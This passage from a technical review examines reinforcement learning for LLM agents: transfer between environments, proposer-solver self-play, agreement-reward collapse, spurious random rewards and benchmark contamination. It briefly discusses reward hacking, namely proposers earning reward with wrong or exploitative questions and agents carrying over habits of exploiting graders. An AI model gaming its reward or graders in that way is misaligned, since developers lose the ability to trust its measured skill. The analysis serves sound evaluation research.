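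Training in the first environment did not usually improve scores in the second. In Xi and colleagues' results, agents trained in both outscored agents trained only in the second in 5 of the 20 pairs, and their average score was 2.3 points lower. The paper nevertheless describes their scores as matching or exceeding those of agents trained only in the second environment.

Scores held up less well in environments outside the training pair. An agent trained on ALFWorld and then WebShop scored 49.7 on BabyAI, compared with 72.9 after ALFWorld alone and 67.0 before any training. Training order also affected scores on TextCraft, where an agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6, but one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0.

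Training on all five environments gave broadly similar final scores whether the agent trained on them one after another or mixed together. Mixing is a reasonable choice when the developer knows which environments the agent will work in. It can't show whether the agent would cope with a sixth environment, because the agent trained on all five.

Agents may also forget tasks within a single environment. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) kept every checkpoint from GRPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in five domains. In each domain, the best checkpoint solved fewer tasks than all the checkpoints together. Some of this gap would appear even without forgetting, because more attempts give more chances to solve each task, as with pass@k. Running one checkpoint repeatedly would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

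### Does the way rollouts are collected affect transfer?

Wang and colleagues also used their transfer tests for Sokoban agents (new symbols, larger boards and FrozenLake) to compare ways of collecting rollouts. In one experiment, they kept the total number of rollouts per round fixed and varied the number per puzzle, so fewer rollouts per puzzle meant more varied puzzles. They recommend four rollouts per puzzle. Agents trained this way scored 25.4% with new symbols and 21.5% on FrozenLake, compared with 21.5% and 19.5% for agents trained with 16 rollouts per puzzle.

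These differences are too small to support a recommendation. With 256 test puzzles, a score near 25% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{256}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.8. The clearest result is on FrozenLake, where agents trained with only one or two attempts per puzzle scored 12.5%, 9 points below those trained with four. Success on ordinary Sokoban stayed between 19.5% and 21.1% throughout.

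A second experiment varied how many actions the agent could take per turn:

| Actions per turn | Sokoban | New symbols | Larger boards | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 18.4% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 5.1% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 25.8% | 6.3% | 21.1% |
| 6 | 33.6% | 31.6% | 6.6% | 18.4% |
| 7 | 22.3% | 28.5% | 3.9% | 19.5% |

Allowing several actions per turn helped on ordinary Sokoban and on Sokoban with new symbols, and the gains were far larger than the margin of error. Part of the reason is that an agent with five turns and one action per turn can't solve a puzzle that needs six moves. With two or more actions per turn, the overall limit of ten actions applies instead, so the further rise on Sokoban from 16.4% to 33.6% needs another explanation, such as better planning within a turn. The evidence doesn't show whether five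 actions per turn is better than six. On FrozenLake, all the scores with two or more actions per turn are within 3 points of each other. The standard errors cover only the choice of test puzzles, and repeating the training with another random seed could change the scores further.

### What can a held-out gain consist of?

After training, an agent may score higher in an unseen environment because it handles formats and interfaces better, because it has learned a general way of searching or planning, or because it has knowledge that happens to be useful in both the training environment and the new one.

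Better interface habits alone can raise an agent's score substantially. Suppose half of an agent's attempts fail because it writes invalid commands, and it succeeds in 40% of the rest, for a score of 20%. If training in other environments cuts these failures to 20% of attempts, the score rises to 32% even though the agent's choices are no better. Researchers can detect this by reporting invalid actions separately, and by comparing the trained agent with a base model that was briefly trained only to write valid commands.

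How quickly a gain appears is only weak evidence of what the model learned. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its predictions also improved by 5 to 12 points in three other domains, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps. The paper attributes them to general knowledge of how environments behave, since the domains use different formats. But learning to follow instructions more carefully could produce an equally quick gain. The gains were also in prediction, so they don't show that the model would act better.

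Habits learned in one environment can also hurt performance in another. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) studied models that learn from a teacher trained on ALFWorld and then do worse on a customer-service benchmark. It attributes the decline mainly to ALFWorld's particular routine for gathering information, which the models had learned along with more general skills. A habit of exploiting graders could transfer in the same way and be mistaken for skill.

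Each possible source of a gain needs its own control:

| Possible source | Control | Result if this source explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Format and interface habits | Train the base model only to write valid commands | It catches up with the trained agent |
| General search or planning | Change the names and subject but keep the logical structure | The gain remains |
| Knowledge of facts | Replace real names and facts with invented ones | The gain disappears |

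Lv and colleagues used the last two controls. They replaced place names and phone numbers with random strings and used separate databases for training and testing, so their agents could not succeed by remembering answers. The gain on WebShop from training on SearchQA has not been tested this way. An easy first test would be to tell the untrained agent to search for a few key details instead of pasting in the whole request. If its score rose from 28.6 to about 47, the transferred skill would be a search habit that one line of instructions can supply.

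## Can an agent keep improving on tasks it writes itself?

The agents described so far trained on tasks that people wrote or generated. An agent that wrote its own tasks could in principle keep practising after it had learned everything in a fixed set. In this training, called self-play, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and reinforcement learning trains both. Scores usually rise for the first few rounds, but in many systems they then level off or fall.

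### The proposer and solver loop

A round of self-play has roughly these steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks. It can be the same model as the solver with a different prompt, or a separate copy.
2. A filter discards unusable tasks, such as programs that don't run.
3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times.
4. A program grades the attempts. If no program can, the solver's most common answer serves as the answer key.
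5. The solver earns reward for correct answers. The proposer earns reward for tasks of suitable difficulty, judged by how often the solver succeeded.
6. The algorithm updates both roles, and the next round begins.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Python as the grader. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to find the true output. A filter rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. Training began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

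*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained two separate copies of one model, a proposer that wrote mathematics questions in words and a solver that answered them. Each copy trained while the other stayed fixed. No program could check the answers, so *R-Zero* sampled ten for each question and treated the most common one as correct.

### How should the proposer be rewarded?

Let $s$ be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. *Absolute Zero* gives the proposer

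$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*R-Zero* replaces $s$ with $p$, the share of answers that match the most common one, and gives

$$r_{\text{propose}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

It then subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. With ten attempts and no penalty, the two rules compare as follows:

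| Successes (or matching answers) out of 10 | *Absolute Zero* | *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say their rule favours moderate difficulty, but it gives the highest reward to tasks the solver almost always fails. *R-Zero*'s rule favours questions on which half the answers agree. Huang and colleagues justify this with a proof that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, where $p$ is the solver's chance of answering correctly and $\beta$ is a constant. This expression is largest at $p = 1/2$, but it is only a lower bound on the distance, so the solver may have more to learn from a question it rarely gets right.

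The larger problem with *R-Zero*'s rule is that $p$ measures agreement, not accuracy. If a question has two possible readings and the solver's answers split evenly between them, the proposer earns the full reward for a badly written question. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) also notes that the solver's uncertainty doesn't show whether a problem calls for a tool, so it is a poor signal for teaching tool use. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

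Both systems produced gains at first. *Absolute Zero* raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6, but it started from a different Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from an existing method that used human-written problems. On mathematics, *R-Zero* raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 48.1 after one round and 49.1 after three, according to the *R-Zero* project page. Questions from an untrained proposer raised it to 44.4, so training the proposer helped. (None of these comparisons shows how much a random reward would have achieved.)

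### Search agents that write their own questions

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to agents that use a search engine over several turns. The proposer starts from a known answer, searches for facts connected to it, and writes a question that leads to that answer. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so it could get the full reward by writing questions that are wrong.

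To prevent this, Lu and colleagues first give the solver the documents the proposer found and ask it to answer without searching. Only questions it answers correctly enter training. They also mix in four unrelated documents, because the proposer could otherwise exploit the check. For example, a proposer that had read five biographies could ask who was born earliest, which has a clear answer among those five people but not in an open search.

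| Model | Before | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 |

These are average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks. The first model gained 26.4 points but finished slightly below the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which suggests that much of its gain came from learning to follow instructions and use the search tool. Search-R1-7B, which had already trained on human-written search questions, gained less than 2 points.

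Without the check on questions, self-play barely improved the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose from 48.2 to 49.5 on the three simpler benchmarks and from 36.5 to 36.7 on the four that require linking several facts. With the check, the averages rose to 60.0 and 41.6.

Lu and colleagues took the starting answers from existing training datasets, although they describe the method as working without supervision. *Dr. Zero* uses no human-written questions or answers, and its proposer varies how many linked facts a question requires. *Agent0* also starts without outside data. It trains two competing agents from the same base model and lets them use tools over several steps.

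### Which matters more, the filter or the reward?

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested the filter and the rewards separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs that it had written itself, and varied three things:

- The solver's reward came either from the true output or from agreement, meaning the share of its 16 answers that matched.
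- The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed.
- The filter either admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or admitted anything in a readable format.

They ran seven of the eight combinations, and repeated them in an artificial language described below.

| Proposer reward | Solver reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
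|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Untrained model | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The Python agent learned with the filter even when neither reward used the true output. Accuracy fell below 0.01 in every Python run without the filter, even when both rewards used the true output. Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters more for stability than the reward does.

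The two kinds of solver reward seem to fail for different reasons. When the reward was based on true answers, the unfiltered pool filled with programs whose output depends on chance or on how Python displays a number, so the reward carried little information. That can't be the full explanation, because an uninformative reward alone would not push accuracy from 0.14 to almost zero. When the reward was based on agreement, the solver got stuck.

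### The agreement trap

Suppose the solver gives 16 answers, of which 10 are the same wrong answer and 6 are correct. Each wrong answer earns a reward of 10/16 and each correct one earns 6/16. After GRPO compares these rewards with the group average, the wrong answers have an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29, so training makes the mistake more common. Once all 16 answers are the same, each earns the maximum reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer changes the solver, whether or not the answer is right.

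Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In the unfiltered Python runs, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the solver agreed with itself almost perfectly and was almost always wrong. With the filter on, the gap stayed small. Agreement is a useful reward only if the most common answer is usually correct, and a program that crashes has no correct output.

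To test whether Python's quirks caused the decline, the researchers built a version of the task in an artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. A typical expression is MAX(x, ADD(x, y)). Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number, and the model had not seen the language in pretraining. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement still fell well below the untrained model, while those rewarded for truth stayed close to it. The decline therefore doesn't depend on ambiguous outputs. The experiment gives weaker evidence that filtered self-play improves the model, because the filtered runs beat the untrained model by only 0.07 to 0.10, and with 150 test expressions each score has a standard error of about 0.04.

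When the solver was rewarded for agreement, the collapse on Python tasks was faster if the proposer had access to the truth. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver quickly settles on a single answer. The reward rule may also contribute. The proposer earns one minus the solver's true success rate, so it is rewarded for finding more tasks on which the solver's answers agree but are wrong. The effect may not be general, though. In the artificial language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other.

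### What happens when the filter leaks?

In runs where neither reward used ground truth, Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of invalid programs through the filter. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new tasks of the same kind barely changed (0.668 compared with 0.674). Accuracy on the new tasks was 0.651 at a leak rate of 20% and 0.004 at 40%.

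This failure barely showed in a mixed score that also covers easier and less closely related tasks. At the 40% leak rate, the score was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. That comparison alone would suggest a healthy run, but with a strict filter the same score reached 0.619.

Errors do more harm in this loop than they should in training on fixed tasks. Pu and colleagues cite a proof that, on a fixed set of tasks, an unreliable grader does harm only when it accepts bad results more often than good ones. Here the filter accepted every valid program and 40% of the invalid ones. In self-play, bad tasks also affect what the proposer writes next, so errors can build up.

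The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of invalid programs. Accuracy on new tasks of the same kind was 0.420 at step 450, far below the 0.668 from the run that let in 5% throughout. Either the timing matters a great deal or results vary widely between runs.

### Why can't the solver's success rate measure progress?

Success rates from different rounds are not comparable when an agent writes its own tasks. In *R-Zero*, the reward pushes the rate of agreement among the solver's answers towards one half in every round, however much the solver has improved. A filter strengthens this effect by keeping only questions on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree.

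Huang and colleagues separated the solver's ability from question difficulty by testing solvers from different rounds on questions from different rounds. They used 200 questions per round and took GPT-4o's answers as correct. The table gives the percentage of questions each solver answered correctly.

| Questions from | Base model | Solver, round 1 | Solver, round 2 | Solver, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
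| Round 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Round 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Round 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |

On questions from its own round, the solver's score fell from 59.0 to 51.5 and then 50.5, as if training were making it worse. But the third solver did better than the first on all three sets. The overall change splits into a part due to the solver and a part due to the questions:

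$$50.5 - 59.0 = \underbrace{(61.0 - 59.0)}_{\text{better solver}} + \underbrace{(50.5 - 61.0)}_{\text{different questions}} = 2.0 - 10.5$$

Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions got harder because the first solver's score dropped from 59.0 on the first set to 47.0 on the third. However, that solver had trained on questions from the first proposer, so the first set may have been more familiar to it. The base model, which had trained on none of the questions, found the second set easier than the first. The solver's improvement of 0.5 to 3.5 points is also small for sets of 200 questions.

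Lu and colleagues' results with search agents show that a solver's success rate on the proposer's questions can overstate or understate its improvement. When they trained only the solver, its success rate climbed to about 90%, while its scores on outside benchmarks rose and then fell. When they trained both the solver and the proposer, the success rate eventually dipped while the benchmark scores kept rising.

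### Why does improvement stop?

*R-Zero*'s answer key got worse as training went on. In a separate check, the researchers used Gemini to grade the answers that the 4-billion-parameter model had treated as correct:

| Round | Mathematics score | Training answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. The score was still rising when about half the answers were wrong, whereas a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also reduces the variety of that output.

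Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found signs of this in their own runs of *R-Zero*. (This is not the Yu team that measured the causal importance of reasoning.) The variety of word pairs in the questions fell by almost half in the first 50 steps, then rose again, mainly because the questions had become much longer. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to the added length.

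A strict filter prevents collapse, but the agent can still stop improving. In Pu and colleagues' strictly filtered runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs eventually qualified for training. The agent learned quickly from new programs for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old ones, and stopped improving after about step 440.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a general explanation. (This is another Liu group not mentioned before.) They argue that self-play lasts only if each round's data contains more that the model can learn. To define this, they look for the model $P$ that describes the data $X$ most briefly, among models within a given limit on size and computation:

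$$\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The first term is the length of the model, which represents the patterns it captures. The second is what remains unpredictable. Learnable information is the length of the best model. Trivial tasks contain few patterns, and tasks that are too hard look like noise, so the solver learns little from either.

One objection to self-play is that a model can't get new information from its own weights. Liu and colleagues reply that a model with limited computing power may not be able to use everything its weights contain, and self-play can turn some of it into patterns that the model can learn. In chess, for example, the rules determine the best move in every position, but a program still has to play many games to find good moves.

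In a small experiment with *Absolute Zero*'s task types, the estimated amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply between rounds instead of rising, and the solver got worse. This result fits the theory but doesn't show that adding learnable information would have kept the solver improving. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that some learnable patterns may be useless for the task.

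### What makes self-play last longer?

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest run of improvement. It adds a judge, a model that scores the solver's answers, and trains it alongside the proposer and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. The solver's answer should beat the proposer's, and an answer assembled from solved subproblems should beat one written in a single attempt.

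The scores of an agent trained from Qwen3-4B-Base rose through all ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. In the same tests, *R-Zero* and a related method peaked after two rounds. When the judge was frozen, improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

Training the judge explains only part of the advantage. On checkable tasks, *J-Zero* beat *R-Zero* by 4.7 points with a trained judge and by 3.1 with a frozen one. The training pairs were unreliable at first. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the answer assembled from subproblems only 21% of the time, although this later rose to between 70% and 80%. Despite the "Zero" in its name, *J-Zero* relied on outside data from the start, because its judge began as an existing reward model trained on preference data curated by people and AI systems.

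Yu and colleagues added outside information directly, using 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples). The proposer receives up to five of these examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on a mixture of the examples and the proposer's questions. The table gives average scores on nine reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
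|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| *R-Zero* | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Self-play with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| Self-play with 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All the human data, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The human examples delayed the plateau and kept the questions varied and stable in length. With 5% of the data, the larger model slightly outperformed one trained on the whole collection, while the smaller model remained 3.6 points behind. But the solver also trained directly on the human examples, so some of the gain may have come from that training alone. Yu and colleagues tested the method without its other components but not without self-play. Training a solver on only the same 2,300 or 11,600 human examples would show how much the self-written questions add.

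## Could leaked answers or answer format explain the gain?

Most of the self-play systems described above trained Qwen models and reported gains on public mathematics benchmarks. Qwen models' scores on such benchmarks can rise substantially even when the reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. They tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training. They tried five rewards, each either 1 or 0:

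| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, only on questions where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Among other model families, OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved clearly only when rewarded for correct answers, and spurious rewards almost never helped Llama models.

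A reward assigned by coin toss carries no information about which answers are correct, so the gain must draw on something the model already had. The model may have memorised the answers, or it may have been able to solve the problems but answered in an unsuitable format. The training algorithm may also favour some of the model's existing behaviours regardless of the reward. More than one of these explanations can be true.

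### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each test question and let them continue. They counted how often a model reproduced the rest of the question word for word, and how often its continuation contained the right answer.

| Model | Test | Question completed exactly | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
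| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

It is hard to see how Qwen could complete half of the MATH-500 questions without having met them in training. It also completed six of the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME competition, but none from 2025. Shao and colleagues' gains follow the same pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while on AIME 2025 the gains from all rewards except the correct one ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. (One question is worth 3.3 points.)

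To remove leakage altogether, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five or ten steps. Exact answers were rare, so they gave partial credit. If $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ the correct one and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

An answer of 190 when the correct value is 200 earns a reward of 0.475. With this reward scheme, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training erratic and brought small gains at most, while rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

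Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked answers were the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. But the new test removed the need to choose a method as well as the leaked answers. The model only has to calculate the expressions, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might not help on the new test.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recalled answers inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model assigned increasing probability to the answers to MATH-500 questions, while the text as a whole became less probable. In Llama, both became less probable. The researchers then treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards. Restoring part of layers 18 to 20 to its original weights lowered accuracy on these questions from 98% to 86%, but accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

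These layers may hold something more general than memorised answers, for two reasons. First, the base model already scored 78% on the "leaked" MATH-500 questions in the same test, so it could already answer many of them. Second, Yan and colleagues also found a drop from 88% to 72% on Minerva, which they treat as contaminated because its scores rose so much, but in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of Minerva questions.

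A more selective test gives a smaller estimate of how much of the gain was recall. Yan and colleagues built a recall detector and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it detected recall. It did so on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer correctly in training, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong. It detected no recall on the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. These results are good evidence that some of the gain was recall, but they directly account for only 15% of the newly correct answers.

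### Had the model only learned the format?

Developers usually test a model with a chat template, a set of markers that divides a conversation into turns. A base model may never have trained on those markers. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored substantially lower with its template than without it. Most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the performance the model already had without the template.

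The wording of the prompt matters as well. Shao and colleagues compared five prompts on the untrained model:

| Prompt | MATH-500 | Answers the grader could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From a study of evaluation methods | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

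The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note on the same work, highlights the last row. A paragraph of dummy Latin raised the score by 19.4 points with no training at all, nearly as much as the coin toss did. Readable answers increased by only 5.2 points, so most of the improvement came from better answers and not from easier grading. (Other meaningless prompts did not always help.)

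Shao and colleagues found that part of the gain comes from the model writing code more often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses and predicted the output, since it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which would account for roughly half of the gain.

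They also tested the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score by 15 points, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Other habits must matter too, because incorrect rewards still helped on MATH-500 when responses with code could not earn them.

The code habit may itself come from leaked material. In Shao and colleagues' examples, the model still wrote code when they changed the numbers in a question, but not when they rewrote the problem as a story. A model that had read many worked solutions might recall the method when it sees familiar wording, even if it doesn't recall the answer.

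### Can the training algorithm favour old habits?

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping explains how random rewards can push a model in a particular direction, even though the average advantage of any response is zero. With the usual limit of 20% on the change in a token's probability, a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before it was clipped, which is impossible. A token with a probability of 0.02 is clipped at 0.024. Over many random updates, this would strengthen the model's common habits at the expense of rare ones.

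Without clipping, random rewards no longer helped on average, although some individual runs improved greatly. Two of the three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, so the model had less opportunity to change in those runs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Chen teams mentioned earlier) trained the same model with similar settings and found the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs because, with random rewards, the larger part of the update has no consistent direction and tends to cancel out, whereas a small but consistent effect can add up.

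Chen and colleagues also tested whether lower entropy explains the gains. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but scores could improve in either case, so neither a fall nor a rise in entropy can be the general cause.

Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. If $n_c$ of the $G$ responses to a question are correct, random rewards deprive the correct ones of an expected

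$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in total reward above the group average, compared with accurate rewards. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. But it is also 1.75 if only two are correct. The formula explains why training does a strong model less damage, but not why the model improves.

Random rewards also produced gains outside the Qwen family. Without clipping, they raised a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though the run later collapsed. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against contamination, but they also report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on this benchmark, so leaked answers could still explain the gain.

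### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the effect to find out what a model is almost able to do. They trained saved copies of OLMo-2 from different points in its development on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. The next stage of OLMo-2's development used more curated and task-focused data. Soon after this stage began, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

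That average covers eight runs with very different results. Four reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the others gained far less or nothing. The average gain also rose and fell between checkpoints, exceeding 10 points at only three of the twelve from this stage.

Mao and colleagues then trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. With the other set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Chen and colleagues' explanation depends on the accuracy of the responses, which can't account for these differences because both checkpoints trained on the same ones.

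In another experiment they replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer in a set format, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither version contained any problems to learn from, so in the successful runs the model probably learned to respond in the expected style. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be this superficial.

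A random reward provably carries no information about which answers are correct, so the average score over all runs is a fair measure of what was already in the model. The best run's score is not a fair measure, because choosing that run requires knowing the test scores.

Mao and colleagues' results appear to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards don't reliably help on new problems. Both can be right if the word problems resembled OLMo-2's training data more closely than the random expressions resembled Qwen's. A model can't recall answers to new problems, but it can still use a familiar method or style of answering. Leaked answers are therefore the best explanation for part of the gain on MATH-500, but they don't explain the general effect well.

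### Which agent results are exposed?

Leaked answers can inflate the difference between an agent's scores before and after training, because the base model may recall an answer only occasionally and training can make that recall more reliable. Leakage can also distort pass@k, since a base model with many attempts has many chances to produce an answer it has memorized.

The self-play gains in mathematics are the most open to explanation by leaked answers or answer format. *R-Zero* started from Qwen3 models, and Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Qwen3 much like those in Qwen2.5. *Absolute Zero* is one of the few systems tested on a second model family, and its gain was much smaller on Llama than on Qwen. The choice of model family may also partly explain why the two studies of transfer between environments disagree.

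Leaked answers are less likely to explain other results. Sokoban and FrozenLake boards come from a generator, so an agent is unlikely to have memorised their solutions. Zhai and colleagues' base model could solve almost none of the bridge questions without searching, so it could have recalled few of the answers. Sun and colleagues invented both the puzzles and the programming language for their Manufactoria test. But all of these results come mainly from Qwen models, and even on new tasks, some of the gain could come from learning the answer format.

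SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark for software repair, gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on their fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI judged in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

These two faults can reinforce each other. If a test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions, an agent that remembers the original fix will pass, while one that works out its own correct fix will fail. Training could then raise the score by strengthening recall. As with the truncated questions, one could check for recall by withholding the code and asking the agent which file needs to change.

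### Controls for a training study

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to how much correct rewards seem to teach. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 78.5% after training with them:

| Compared with | Score | Gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, default prompt | 49.4% | 29.1 |
| Untrained model, placeholder prompt | 68.8% | 9.7 |
| Model trained with random rewards | 70.8% | 7.7 |

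In a random-reward control for an agent, researchers should randomise the reward for completing the task but keep any penalty for invalid commands, so that the control agent can also learn the format. They should do several runs, because if half succeed, as in Mao and colleagues' experiment, a single run has a 50% chance of missing the effect and four runs have a 6% chance. The difference between the control and real runs doesn't measure new skill exactly, because correct rewards may produce the same improvement in a different way. In Shao and colleagues' runs with correct rewards, code use first rose and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

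As a baseline, researchers should give the untrained model the best prompt they can find. They should include a prompt without the chat template among the candidates and choose between them using questions outside the test set. They should tune the trained model's prompt with the same effort.

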